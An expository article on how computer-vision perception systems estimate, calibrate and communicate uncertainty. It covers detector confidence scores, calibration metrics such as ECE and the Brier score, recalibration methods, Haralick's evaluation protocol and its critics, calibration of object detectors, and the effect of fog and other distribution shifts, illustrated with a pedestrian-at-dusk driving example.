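# Uncertainty and failure modes in computer-vision systems: how they are estimated, combined and communicated

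## How perception systems are built and what their outputs mean

Computer vision is the part of computing that extracts information about the world from images. *Overview of Work in Empirical Evaluation of Computer Vision Algorithms* (Bowyer and Phillips, 1998) dates the field's emergence to the 1960s and remarks that its problems proved much harder than people had assumed. Vision programs now read medical scans, inspect factory parts and help drive cars. Such a program is usually part of a perception system, the sensors and software that turn raw measurements into statements about objects, positions and motion. A person or another program then acts on these statements.

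Some of a perception system's outputs are wrong, and whoever acts on them needs some idea of which ones. This is hard to tell, partly because the system consists of several modules, and each module passes its errors to the next as input.

### A pedestrian at dusk

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a suburban road just after sunset when a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The figures are invented, but the way tasks are split between the system's components is typical.

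The camera produces an image about thirty times a second. Each image is a grid of a few million brightness and colour values, with no labels showing which ones belong to a person. In poor light, the camera needs either a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves, or more amplification, which adds grain.

An object detector, now usually a neural network trained on many images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects, takes in one image and returns a list. Each entry has a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A woman in the image might be listed as "pedestrian, 0.62". Most detectors generate many weak candidates and drop those that score below a threshold chosen by the engineers. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the woman on the list, but a threshold of 0.7 would remove her, and later modules would then receive no information about her from the camera.

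The tracker links boxes across successive images, treating a box and the slightly shifted one before it as the same object. It smooths out the jitter and outputs an identity and a direction of travel, such as "object 17, pedestrian, moving left". Many trackers start a track only after several consecutive detections, to screen out brief false ones. This rule can also delay or miss a real pedestrian who is detected only intermittently, as may happen at dusk.

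Fusion combines the track with data from other sensors, such as radar, which measures distance and closing speed from radio echoes, or lidar, which does something similar with laser pulses. Neither depends on daylight. The module matches objects by position and outputs a single description: a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, give or take 1 metre, walking towards the lane at 1.4 metres a second. Without the camera track, the module might have had only an unlabelled radar echo, which could equally have come from a signpost.

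Motion prediction uses this description to estimate what she might do next, say a 70% chance that she keeps walking and a 30% chance that she stops. The planner then chooses how to steer and brake. With half a second of delay and firm braking, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. It can therefore lose about 1.4 seconds, or some forty images, before braking alone can no longer prevent a collision.

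In a simple design, the tracker uses the 0.62 score to accept the box, then passes only the position and label to the planner. The planner therefore receives the same message for an uncertain detection of a pedestrian as for a clear one. Some newer systems replace several of these modules with one large network. This reduces the number of hand-overs, but someone still has to decide how far to trust the network's output.

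### What a confidence score means

A detector's score of 0.62 may not be a trustworthy probability. Training raises the score for boxes that match a real object and lowers it for boxes that do not, but this alone does not guarantee that 62% of the boxes scored at 0.62 are right. A detector is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are right.

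Calibration is useful, but a calibrated detector can still give no warning of its errors. Suppose two detectors each report 100 pedestrians, and 90 of each detector's reports are correct.

| Detector | Score given | Reports with that score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 0.975 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| B | 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The two detectors are equally accurate, and both are perfectly calibrated. But A gives every report the same score, so a planner can only discount all of them slightly. With B, a planner that checks the 20 low-scoring reports against the radar will check 8 of the 10 errors. A third detector could be just as accurate but score every report 0.99. That score would be worse than useless, because it would lead the planner to rely on the reports more than the detector's accuracy justifies.

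Calibration also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.8 to 900 boxes by day and 100 at dusk, and 738 of the daytime boxes and 62 of the dusk boxes are correct. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 boxes are correct, which matches the score. But only 62% are correct at dusk, when the woman in the dark coat is crossing. If the training images came mostly from daylight, the evening drive is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

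Coverage is the counterpart of calibration for quantities such as distance. It is the share of stated intervals or sets that contain the true value. If engineers intend "40 metres, give or take 1 metre" as a 90% interval, but a later survey shows that only 70 of 100 such intervals contain the true distance, coverage is 70% and the intervals are too narrow.

A missed detection is a real object that the system does not report, so it has no box and no confidence score. The table above therefore omits every missed pedestrian, and adjusting its scores would not add them. When misses or other errors recur in a way that someone can describe, such as "misses people in dark clothing against an unlit verge", they form a failure mode. Knowing about a failure mode lets engineers look for more cases of it or, in this example, keep the car off unlit roads at night.

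A system may be unsure for two broad reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the scene or the sensor, as when grain in a dark image hides the outline of a coat. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when its training images included hardly anyone in a wheelchair. More training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

### Haralick's argument

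Establishing how well a chain of modules performs was a problem long before neural detectors. Haralick (1992), in *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision*, observed that vision algorithms consist of sub-algorithms, often applied in sequence, and argued that an engineer can determine the performance of the whole if she has the performance of each part. But nobody had established the performance of most published algorithms, which he called "an awful state of affairs" for the people who had to build working machines. He attributed this to the culture of the field, where researchers had published to show that a task was possible at all and, while that was the interesting question, could put off measuring performance.

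His remedy was an experimental protocol, an idea that he had already put forward in *Methodology for Experimental Computer Vision* (1989). Testing an algorithm on perfect data tells an engineer little, on his view, because perfect input ought to yield perfect output and an algorithm that fails there is simply faulty. The thing to measure is how imperfections in the input become imperfections in the output. That calls for a model of the ideal world, a model of the random perturbations that spoil it, and a criterion *e* that puts a number on the gap between the ideal output and the computed one. Haralick then sorts the variables into four groups (the pedestrian examples are additions):

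- *z*, the quantities that the algorithm has to estimate, such as where the pedestrian is;
- *w*, nuisance variables that merely supply variety, such as her pose;
- *y*, the degree of degradation: contrast, noise, how much of her a parked car hides;
- *x*, the tuning constants of the algorithm, such as the detector's threshold.

The experimenter sets *x* and *y* at regular steps, draws *z* and *w* evenly from their permitted ranges, and runs the algorithm on the resulting images, real or synthetic, to get estimates *ẑ*. This gives the expected error E[*e*(*z*, *ẑ*)] as a function of *x* and *y*. For the dusk detector, the result would be a table of error by light level and threshold, whereas a published paper might report one overall percentage. Because the combinations quickly outnumber the images anyone can collect, Haralick suggests a Latin square, which spreads a limited number of trials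 evenly over the values of several variables.

The protocol distinguishes small disturbances, which may affect every piece of data slightly, from large ones, which replace a few pieces with values unrelated to the truth. Haralick notes that algorithms that cope almost perfectly with small disturbances often fail under large ones, and he reserves the word "robust" for algorithms that don't. The protocol also covers changes in the unit of data along the pipeline. An edge-linking step takes in pixels and puts out groups of pixels, and the next step turns the groups into curves. Position errors and false alarms describe the first input well enough, but the final output also needs a description of curves wrongly split or joined. The data passed from each step to the next may therefore need its own error model. In *Random Perturbation Models and Performance Characterization in Computer Vision*,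 Ramesh and Haralick worked on such models, with parameters that correspond to the probabilities of a missed feature, a false alarm and a wrong grouping. They proposed using the models to choose an algorithm's thresholds automatically.

The protocol also covers a distinction close to the one between detectors A and B. Haralick writes that an algorithm can estimate whether its own result is reliable, for instance by estimating the noise in its input and carrying it through the calculation. It can then err by reporting an unreliable result as reliable or by rejecting a good one. (He calls the first error a "misdetection", which is different from missing a pedestrian.) Changing the acceptance threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, and plotting the two rates gives a curve. One can then measure the size of the remaining error over the accepted results alone. Detector A has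 only a single score, so its user must accept all its reports or none.

Anyone who tests an algorithm against a requirement must state how often the test will give the wrong result. A detector that misses exactly 1% of pedestrians will detect all 300 in a trial about one time in twenty. The number of test images needed depends on how often such false acceptances can be tolerated. Haralick complains in *Experimental Protocol For Document Image Algorithm Evaluation* that papers mostly give a single estimate of performance, which is not enough when there is a requirement to meet.

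Two of Haralick's assumptions look shaky for present-day systems. The first is that perfect input implies perfect output. A trained detector can miss a pedestrian in a sharp, well-lit image because nothing like her was in its training data, so measuring image degradation is not enough. The second is that the performance of the parts determines the performance of the whole, which holds only if we also know how the parts' errors are related. Suppose that the camera detector and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 100. Both will miss the same person once in 10,000 times if their misses are unrelated, but once in 100 if they always miss the same people. Haralick's tables would be more useful here than single miss rates because they give performance at each level of degradation. A shared cause such as a parked van would show up in both sensors' tables, but only if someone had thought to include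 it in *y*.

### Replies and objections

In September 1994, the journal *CVGIP: Image Understanding* printed Haralick's paper with five short replies and a rejoinder from him. VisionBib's bibliography page *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision* lists the respondents as Cinque, Guerra and Levialdi; Weng and Huang; Meer; Shirai; and Draper and Beveridge. At least two of them later worked on evaluation. Bowyer and Phillips's 1998 overview describes a paper Meer co-wrote on resampling methods for testing motion estimators, and Beveridge co-wrote a 2008 guide to best practices, *Performance characterization in computer vision*, with Thacker, Clark and colleagues.

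Förstner's 1996 workshop paper, *Pros and Cons Against Performance Characterization of Vision Algorithms*, gives the fullest list of reasons for thinking the programme impractical, although he supports it. The paper collects ten objections that he kept hearing. He grants that each is correct to some extent, and some of his answers are stronger than others.

Förstner is most persuasive when he answers the complaint that the models are wrong. All models are wrong, strictly speaking, and an engineer needs one that is good enough for the task. His example is depth from a pair of cameras. If *c* is the focal length, *b* the distance between the cameras and *p* the shift of an object between the two images, the depth is *z* = *cb*/*p*, and an error σ<sub>*p*</sub> in the shift produces a depth error of about (*z*²/*cb*)σ<sub>*p*</sub>. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, cameras 30 centimetres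 apart and an error of a quarter of a pixel in the shift, the depth error is 8 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres and 1.3 metres at 40. The formula ignores errors in *c* and *b*, but an engineer can calculate whether they matter for a given pair of cameras. Förstner concedes that accuracies predicted from inside a model are nearly always too optimistic, and he names neglected correlations as one cause.

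A harder objection to answer is that a network of interacting algorithms is too complex for anyone to carry quality measures through it. Förstner proposes grouping modules into levels and assessing each level in turn. He reports good experience with long chains of image-analysis steps, which shows that the approach can work in some systems designed for it. Tuning adds to the complexity, because *n* procedures with *p* parameters each, and *d* possible values per parameter, allow *d*<sup>*np*</sup> settings. Five procedures with three parameters each, and four values per parameter, already allow about a billion. Förstner would keep only parameters with a clear meaning, such as the physical size of the object sought.

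Testing is also expensive because it requires ground truth, an independent record of what was really in the scene. Even then, success on any number of examples does not guarantee that the next one will be of the same kind, a problem known as distribution shift. Förstner proposes that universities and companies share the cost and use simulated images in place of some real ones, though he accepts that simulation cannot replace real trials. He gives a weaker answer to the objection that careers do not reward testing. Conferences preferred new ideas to tested old ones, so doctoral students, who did much of the research, favored new ideas too.

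In response to the argument that vision is only one module in a larger system, Förstner proposed a design he called a traffic light program, in which each module returns its result with a colour. Green means that the result is correct, with its quality stated; yellow means that it may be correct but needs checking, with the possible errors listed; and red means that there is no result or a certainly wrong one, with possible causes listed. At dusk, a yellow from a pedestrian detector could prompt the planner to slow the car while the radar gathers more echoes. Förstner illustrates the scheme with edge detection, where a formula gives the position error from the noise and the steepness of the brightness change. No comparable formula exists for a neural pedestrian detector. If such a detector misses a pedestrian entirely in an image that seems ordinary, it will report an empty road and mark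 the result green.

Bowyer and Phillips judged in 1998 that the field had mostly not yet heeded the calls for evaluation, though this had begun to change. They describe one attempt to compare methods of recovering shape from stereo images in which only three of five groups completed enough of the work to report results. Independent tests on common images were more successful. In the FERET face-recognition tests, held three times between 1994 and 1996, the organisers gave developers some of the images and kept others for testing. A buyer could learn from the results which program did best on those images. But an engineer who wanted to feed the program's output into another module would still not have known how its errors change as the input gets worse, which is the information Haralick had asked for.

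## Making confidence scores match error rates

Engineers can test whether a model's scores are calibrated and correct those that are not. The methods are easiest to follow for image classifiers, which give exactly one answer for every image and so have no missed detections. Object detectors can miss objects, which makes their calibration harder to define.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier assigns a whole image *x* to one of several classes. Its output *f*(*x*) is a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, call such a model calibrated if, for every list *p* and every class *k*,

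P(true class = *k* | *f*(*x*) = *p*) = *p<sub>k</sub>*

A classifier is fully calibrated if, among all the images that receive the same list of class probabilities *p*, the share that belongs to each class *k* is *p<sub>k</sub>*. Researchers usually test a weaker condition that covers only the class with the highest probability. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, warns that this may not be enough where safety depends on a less likely outcome. For example, if a classifier gives 0.70 to "signpost" and 0.25 to "pedestrian", the decision to brake depends on the 0.25, which the usual test does not check.

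To draw a reliability diagram, an engineer runs the model on labelled images that it did not train on and sorts the outputs into bins by score. She then plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's mean score. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), the best known of the 82 calibration metrics that Lane counts, is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of outputs:

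ECE = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*n<sub>j</sub>*/*n*) |acc<sub>*j*</sub> − conf<sub>*j*</sub>|

Here *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of outputs in bin *j*, acc<sub>*j*</sub> is the share that are right and conf<sub>*j*</sub> is their mean score. Suppose one bin has 60 outputs with a mean confidence of 0.95, of which 51 are right, and another has 40 outputs with a mean confidence of 0.60, of which 26 are right. The accuracies are 0.85 and 0.65, so the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

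The ECE depends on the bins. If the same 100 outputs are put in a single wide bin, their mean confidence is 0.81, their accuracy is 0.77, and the ECE falls to 0.04, because the underconfidence of one group cancels part of the overconfidence of the other. Very narrow bins can make the ECE too high. Ten outputs with confidence of about 0.70, seven of them right, are as well calibrated as ten outputs can be. But if slight differences in score put each output in its own bin, every bin has a gap of about 0.3 or 0.7, and the ECE is 0.42.

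Chance also adds to the error. If outputs at 0.60 are right 60% of the time, the accuracy in a sample of 40 will typically differ from 60% by about 8 percentage points, so the 5-point gap in the example is weak evidence of miscalibration. The 10-point gap at 0.95 is more than three times what chance would typically produce. Because the formula adds up absolute gaps, gaps due to chance never cancel out, so even a perfectly calibrated model will nearly always have an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Lane describes resampling methods for estimating how uncertain such a figure is.

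The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. For an output with confidence *c*, the Brier score is (1 − *c*)² if the output is right and *c*² if it is wrong. The log loss is −ln *c* if it is right and −ln(1 − *c*) if it is wrong. Both are averages over all outputs, and lower is better. Statisticians call them proper scoring rules, because a model gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If outputs of some kind are right with probability *q*, the expected score is

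*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is zero only when *c* = *q*. The second term does not depend on *c* and is small when *q* is close to 0 or 1, which means the model's outputs fall into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

The table below gives the three measures for the worked example, where every output's score equals its group's mean, and after each of two changes to the scores.

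| Scores given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.60 (original) | 0.08 | 0.1745 | 0.557 |
| 0.77 for every output | 0 | 0.1771 | 0.539 |
| 0.85 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.1675 | 0.513 |

The single score of 0.77 has a perfect ECE but is as uninformative as detector A's 0.90. The Brier score and the log loss both rank the last row best. They disagree about the other two rows because the log loss penalises the nine errors at 0.95 much more heavily than the Brier score does. Both measures mix calibration with the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones, so a poor value does not show which of the two needs work. A reliability diagram is still useful for telling which it is.

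The choice of measure can change which method looks best. In *When to Act* (2026), a study of robots that predict what a person intends to do, one correction, temperature scaling, had a lower ECE than another, Platt scaling (0.071 against 0.085). But Platt scaling had a better log loss (2.06 against 2.22) and Brier score.

### Recalibrating a trained model

Recalibration changes a network's confidence scores without changing the network itself. An engineer uses labelled data that the network did not train on to fit a function from raw scores to corrected ones, then applies that function once the system is in use.

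Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to held-out data. The engineer first converts each score *p* to log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any real value. She then chooses the *a* and *b* that give the lowest log loss on the held-out data when *az* + *b* replaces *z*. The corrected probability is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*az*+*b*)</sup>). In the worked example, *a* and *b* are both about 0.44, and the correction changes 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.60 to 0.65.

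Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature *T*. The engineer divides the network's raw class outputs by *T* before converting them into probabilities, again choosing the value with the lowest log loss. A *T* above 1 lowers the top probability and a *T* below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. But a single *T* cannot lower some scores and raise others. If the model in the example gives only one score per output, a *T* of 1.7 lowers 0.95 to 0.85 but also lowers 0.60 to 0.56, although the 0.60 score should have gone up.

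Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the correction except that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. The engineer sorts the held-out outputs from lowest score to highest and marks each correct one 1 and each wrong one 0. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, she replaces both with their average, repeating this and merging whole blocks if necessary, until the values never fall. For example, if five outputs have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and results of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the second and third results are out of order. They merge at 0.5, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

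The last two values show a weakness of the method. The highest-scoring outputs in the held-out data were all right, so every later output with such a score gets a confidence of exactly 1, and a single error there has an infinite log loss. *Beyond ECE* (2026) measured this risk on 15 datasets with XGBoost, which is based on decision trees and is not a vision model. By the paper's own risk indicator, the raw scores were risky on 6 datasets. Isotonic regression raised that number to 11, although it reduces ECE effectively, and Platt scaling lowered it to 3. An engineer can limit the damage by capping the corrected scores at, say, 0.99.

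### Overconfidence in older and newer classifiers

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017, in the paper that made calibration a popular topic. They found that the networks of the time, such as ResNet, were systematically overconfident. Many later studies agreed, but it is no longer safe to assume that a vision model is overconfident.

Hekler and colleagues compared three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer models tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images and had an ECE of 0.094, while Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, the simplest correction available, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and Vision Transformer's to 0.021, which left the more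 accurate model slightly better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer models are underconfident, but they mention architecture, the amount of training data and training methods that discourage extreme scores as possible reasons.

Results on ImageNet may not carry over to other images. The same researchers adapted four of the designs to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. On these medical images, the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the transformers. Temperature scaling was also more reliable than isotonic regression, which had done better on ImageNet. One likely reason is that isotonic regression is more flexible and so needs more held-out data, and the ultrasound set has only 780 images in total. The "newer" models date from about 2021 to 2023, so an engineer with a 2026 model would do better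 to draw its reliability diagram than to assume it is overconfident or underconfident.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) raises a problem with all three corrections, which treat the label of each held-out image as certain. Suppose six out of ten people call a certain kind of vehicle a van, four call it a truck, and the dataset records "van". A model that answers "van" with a confidence of 1 is then perfectly calibrated against the labels, even though four in ten people would disagree. The paper proposes fitting the correction to the spread of the annotators' answers, which requires several answers per image.

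### Object detectors

A detector has to determine whether an object is present, what class it belongs to and where it is, and it usually gives one score for all three. Researchers usually match a predicted box to a real object by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They count the predicted box as correct if its class is right and its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

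*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger et al., 2020) extends expected calibration error (ECE) to object detectors. Its detection ECE (D-ECE) replaces accuracy with precision, the share of boxes in a bin that are correct. It also bins boxes by position and size, to catch a detector that is calibrated overall but not for, say, small objects at the edge of the image. Using five bins each for confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height gives 3,125 cells, too many for a small test set to fill.

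D-ECE doesn't measure how well a box fits once it has passed the threshold. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) therefore proposed the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE), which compares the mean score in a bin with the precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct boxes. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) removed the threshold. Under its version, LaECE<sub>0</sub>, a score should equal the box's IoU, or 0 if the box matches no object. In one of the paper's examples, the boxes for two cars have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The ideal scores are 1 and 0 under D-ECE, 0.74 and 0 under LaECE, and 0.74 and 0.48 under LaECE<sub>0</sub>.

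The last pair carries the most information about the boxes, but it could still lead a planner to the wrong action. Under LaECE<sub>0</sub>, a score of 0.5 can mean that a pedestrian is certainly there but the box fits badly, or that the box fits perfectly but the object has an even chance of being a shadow. The car should brake for the certain pedestrian, but might only slow down for the possible shadow. A detector that reported separate probabilities for existence, class and position would avoid this confusion, but would need three calibration tests instead of one.

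IoU is also a poor measure of detection quality for very small objects. If a box is two pixels off both horizontally and vertically, its IoU is 0.88 when the object measures 60 by 60 pixels but only 0.29 when it measures 6 by 6. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies the detection of people in infrared drone images, argues that recalibration cannot repair this because the labels used to fit the correction already count good detections as wrong. The paper replaces IoU with a scale-independent measure of the distance between boxes.

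Kuzucu and colleagues mainly criticize how researchers had been comparing detectors. Researchers commonly calculated D-ECE from boxes scoring above 0.30, but accuracy from the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. No single setting of the detector would produce both sets of boxes, so the two figures together do not describe any system that an engineer could deploy. The threshold of 0.30 also affected the ranking. Cal-DETR, a detector with calibration built into its training, had the lowest D-ECE at exactly 0.30, but temperature scaling of the ordinary detector did much better at every other threshold.

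Accuracy in this protocol means average precision (AP), the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, the share of real objects found. The curve is drawn by adding boxes in order from the highest score to the lowest, so low-scoring boxes cannot reduce the precision already recorded for the boxes above them, and any that find another object raise AP. If an image contains ten pedestrians and a detector's six highest-scoring boxes are all correct, its AP is 0.60. If the detector adds 94 weak boxes, of which only the 50th and 100th in the whole list are correct, AP rises to 0.622. An engineer who chose the score threshold by AP would therefore keep all 92 false boxes.

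The protocol had also made recalibration look weak, because researchers had fitted the corrections on images from a different dataset than the one they tested on. When Kuzucu and colleagues did this with isotonic regression and tested on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, the D-ECE of a standard detector rose from 12.8 to 14.2 percentage points. When they fitted the correction on COCO images instead, it fell to 1.3, compared with 8.7 for Cal-DETR. On Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, Cal-DETR's advantage came partly from being compared with a poorly trained detector. With longer training on larger images, the ordinary detector reached a D-ECE of 2.9 and Cal-DETR 4.0.

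Isotonic regression also reduced LaECE<sub>0</sub> on all 14 detectors tested on COCO, from between 10.6 and 34.4 to between 6.7 and 8.9. These figures are averages over many boxes, however, and recalibration made the scores only slightly more informative about individual boxes. For the standard detector, the typical difference between a single box's score and its IoU fell only from 27 to 23 points.

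*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that post-processing, which turns a network's raw candidates into a final list, strongly affects calibration. An engineer should therefore fit the correction to the boxes that the next module will receive. Joining modules can make the scores miscalibrated again.

Unreliable labels affect detectors even more than classifiers, because annotators can miss objects altogether. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four well-known datasets. The new labels included 40% more objects in the COCO validation images and 60% more in the driving dataset KITTI, though some of the KITTI additions lie in regions that the original annotators had deliberately left out. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or in crowds. Some of the boxes counted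 as false alarms in calibration tests are therefore probably real objects, and a correction learned from the old labels will set their scores too low.

Experts may also disagree about what counts as an object. In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to mark healthy organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from tumours. One marked about 60 per image and the other about 40. The researchers trained ten models on each expert's labels and averaged their scores for each object, counting a zero for any model that didn't detect it. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for 20 models each trained on a mixture of both experts' labels, and accuracy was similar. The test set had only 20 images, but the method makes sense because an object that only one expert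 would mark should get a middling score.

### Detection transformers and missed objects

Much recent work on calibration concerns detection transformers, which produce a fixed number of predictions, typically several hundred, for every image. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) shows why most of these predictions have misleading scores. During training, an algorithm matches each real object with exactly one prediction and labels all the others as background. The network learns to give one prediction per object a meaningful score and to push the scores of the rest towards zero, even when their boxes fit the object well. A score of 0.1 may therefore reflect real uncertainty about an object, or it may belong to a spare prediction for an object that is plainly there.

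Their analysis also gives the score that training rewards when the network cannot tell which prediction the algorithm will choose. For a prediction that has a probability *P* of being paired with a real object, the best total score for "some object" is

*P* / (*P* + *w*(1 − *P*))

where *w* is the weight of background errors in training, typically 0.1. With *P* = 0.5 this comes to 0.91. A low *w* therefore pulls uncertain scores well above the true probability, which is one source of overconfidence that recalibration can undo.

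Park and colleagues propose an object-level calibration error, calculated for each real object rather than each predicted box. For each object, they average the class probabilities of the boxes that overlap it sufficiently and compute a Brier score against the true class. An object with no such box scores 1.0. Unlike D-ECE, this measure gets worse when a detector discards a real pedestrian. It also gets worse when surplus predictions lower the average probability of the true class. When the researchers used each measure to choose Cal-DETR's confidence threshold, AP gave a value near 0, D-ECE gave one near 1, which discards almost every box, and the new measure gave about 0.3. The new measure gave about 0.5 for another detector, so engineers cannot copy the threshold from one model to the next.

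The new measure does not penalise false alarms, because a box over an empty stretch of road overlaps no real object and so is left out of the calculation. It also penalises a confident misclassification more than a missed object. Calling a pedestrian a bicycle with a probability of 0.9 scores 1.81, though that is surely more useful to a planner than no report at all. Used together with a count of false alarms, the measure is still a better guide to choosing a threshold than AP or D-ECE.

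This test requires engineers to know where the real objects are. In operation, a missed pedestrian has no score for recalibration to correct, and misses are common. Co-DETR was among the most accurate public detectors in 2024, but after isotonic regression, at the threshold selected by Kuzucu and colleagues' procedure, it missed 22.7% of the objects in their COCO test images. Lowering the threshold recovers some objects that scored below it, but also adds many false boxes and can't recover objects that produced no candidate box. To express doubt about a place where it detects nothing, a system needs to estimate the probability that the place contains an object.

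### The probability that a region is empty

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, built a detector that can supply one. They borrowed a tool from spatial statistics, the Poisson point process, which describes points scattered at random over an area. The points here are the centres of objects. For every pixel the network estimates an intensity λ, the expected number of centres per unit of area. Adding up the intensity over a region *A* gives the expected number of centres in it, and the probability that it contains none is

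P(no centre in *A*) = exp(−∫<sub>*A*</sub> λ)

If the network predicts an average of 0.05 object centres in the stretch of image ahead of the car, the probability that the stretch is empty is e<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 95%. For a region twice as large with the same intensity, the probability is about 90%.

The part of the training loss that concerns object centres is the total intensity λ over the image minus the sum of ln λ at the true centres. The first term pushes the intensity down everywhere, and the second pushes it up at those centres. A stretch of road with no labelled objects therefore affects training in proportion to its area. The network also estimates the size and class of an object at each pixel, so it can produce ordinary bounding boxes too.

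If a network labels each pixel as road or something else, multiplying the road probabilities of all the pixels in a region gives a poor estimate of the probability that the whole region is road, because it treats the pixels as independent. With 1,000 pixels at 0.999 each, the product is only 0.37, and it shrinks further at higher resolution even though the road has not changed.

To test their model, the researchers placed 50 random boxes of a fixed area in each Cityscapes validation image and compared the predicted probabilities with what the boxes contained. They also recalibrated the pixel-labelling networks separately for each box size, which gives those networks an advantage in the comparison. The ECE for boxes of 1,000 pixels was as follows.

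| Network design | Pixel labels, raw | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | Point process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.2245 | 0.1618 | 0.0544 | 0.0029 |
| HRNet | 0.1443 | 0.1329 | 0.0212 | 0.0019 |
| SegFormer | 0.0593 | 0.0338 | 0.0159 | 0.0018 |

Two ordinary detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, had an expected calibration error of 0.9915 when the researchers treated their scores in the same way. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.5435, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.0023, which was as good as the point process. But that correction worked only for the box size it was fitted to. With other sizes, the error returned to roughly its original level.

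These figures make the point process look better than it is. It predicted whether a box contained the centre of an object, while the pixel-labelling networks predicted whether every pixel was road, which is a different and more varied question. Object centres are also rare. Penquitt and colleagues count about 18 labelled objects per image in the original Cityscapes annotations, so a random box of 1,000 pixels contains a centre less than 1% of the time. A model that reported "99% empty" for every box would also have an ECE close to zero, but it would be no help to a planner. Comparing the point process's Brier score or log loss with that of such a constant answer would show whether it can tell occupied boxes from empty ones. For SegFormer and boxes of 1,500 pixels, the error after Platt scaling is about three and a half times as large as the point process's, which contradicts the researchers'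 statement that recalibrated networks remain at least ten times worse.

A planner also needs more than the locations of box centres. The woman in the dark coat could have her feet in the car's path while the centre of her box lies outside it. Riedlinger and colleagues' model can calculate the probability that no part of any object's box touches a region, and its ECE for this at 1,000 pixels is between 0.07 and 0.11. It is somewhat worse at detecting objects, with a mean AP of 49% to 55%, against 59% for Faster R-CNN. A region also counts as empty if it contains none of the kinds of object in the training labels, which for Cityscapes are people and vehicles, so a region containing only a fallen branch would count as empty. Even so, a planner needs this probability before it moves the car into a space, and an ordinary detector does not provide it.

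### Fog, night and other shifts

Recalibration relies on scores relating to errors in operation as they did in the held-out data. Hekler and colleagues tested it when this condition fails, using ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as fog, snow and blur, at five levels of severity. They fitted every correction on clean images. As the damage grew, accuracy fell faster than confidence. The older models, already overconfident, became more so. The newer ones had started out underconfident, so the faster drop in accuracy partly offset their underconfidence and at first improved their ECE.

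That is also why recalibration can backfire. On clean images it raises an underconfident model's scores, which are then too high when the images get worse. For EVA, temperature scaling worsened ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth. All the other corrections also did harm at those levels. Recalibration still helped when the damage was mild.

Results for detectors are similarly mixed. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on clear Cityscapes images and tested it on similar scenes with artificial fog. The calibration error, LaECE<sub>0</sub>, fell from 18.5 to 10.0, so the correction still worked fairly well in fog. On Obj45K, a set of photographs from a different source than the training images, the error rose slightly, from 16.4 to 17.2. Without some labelled images from the new conditions, an engineer cannot tell whether the correction will help.

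Even in fog, recalibration improved the confidence scores but not the detector's accuracy. Kuzucu and colleagues measure accuracy with an error that combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes. Before recalibration, this error was 57.2 in clear weather and 69.4 in fog. After recalibration, it was 69.5 in fog. This is expected because isotonic regression and Platt scaling keep the boxes of a class in the same order, apart from ties, so they cannot rank a real pedestrian above a false one that had a higher score.

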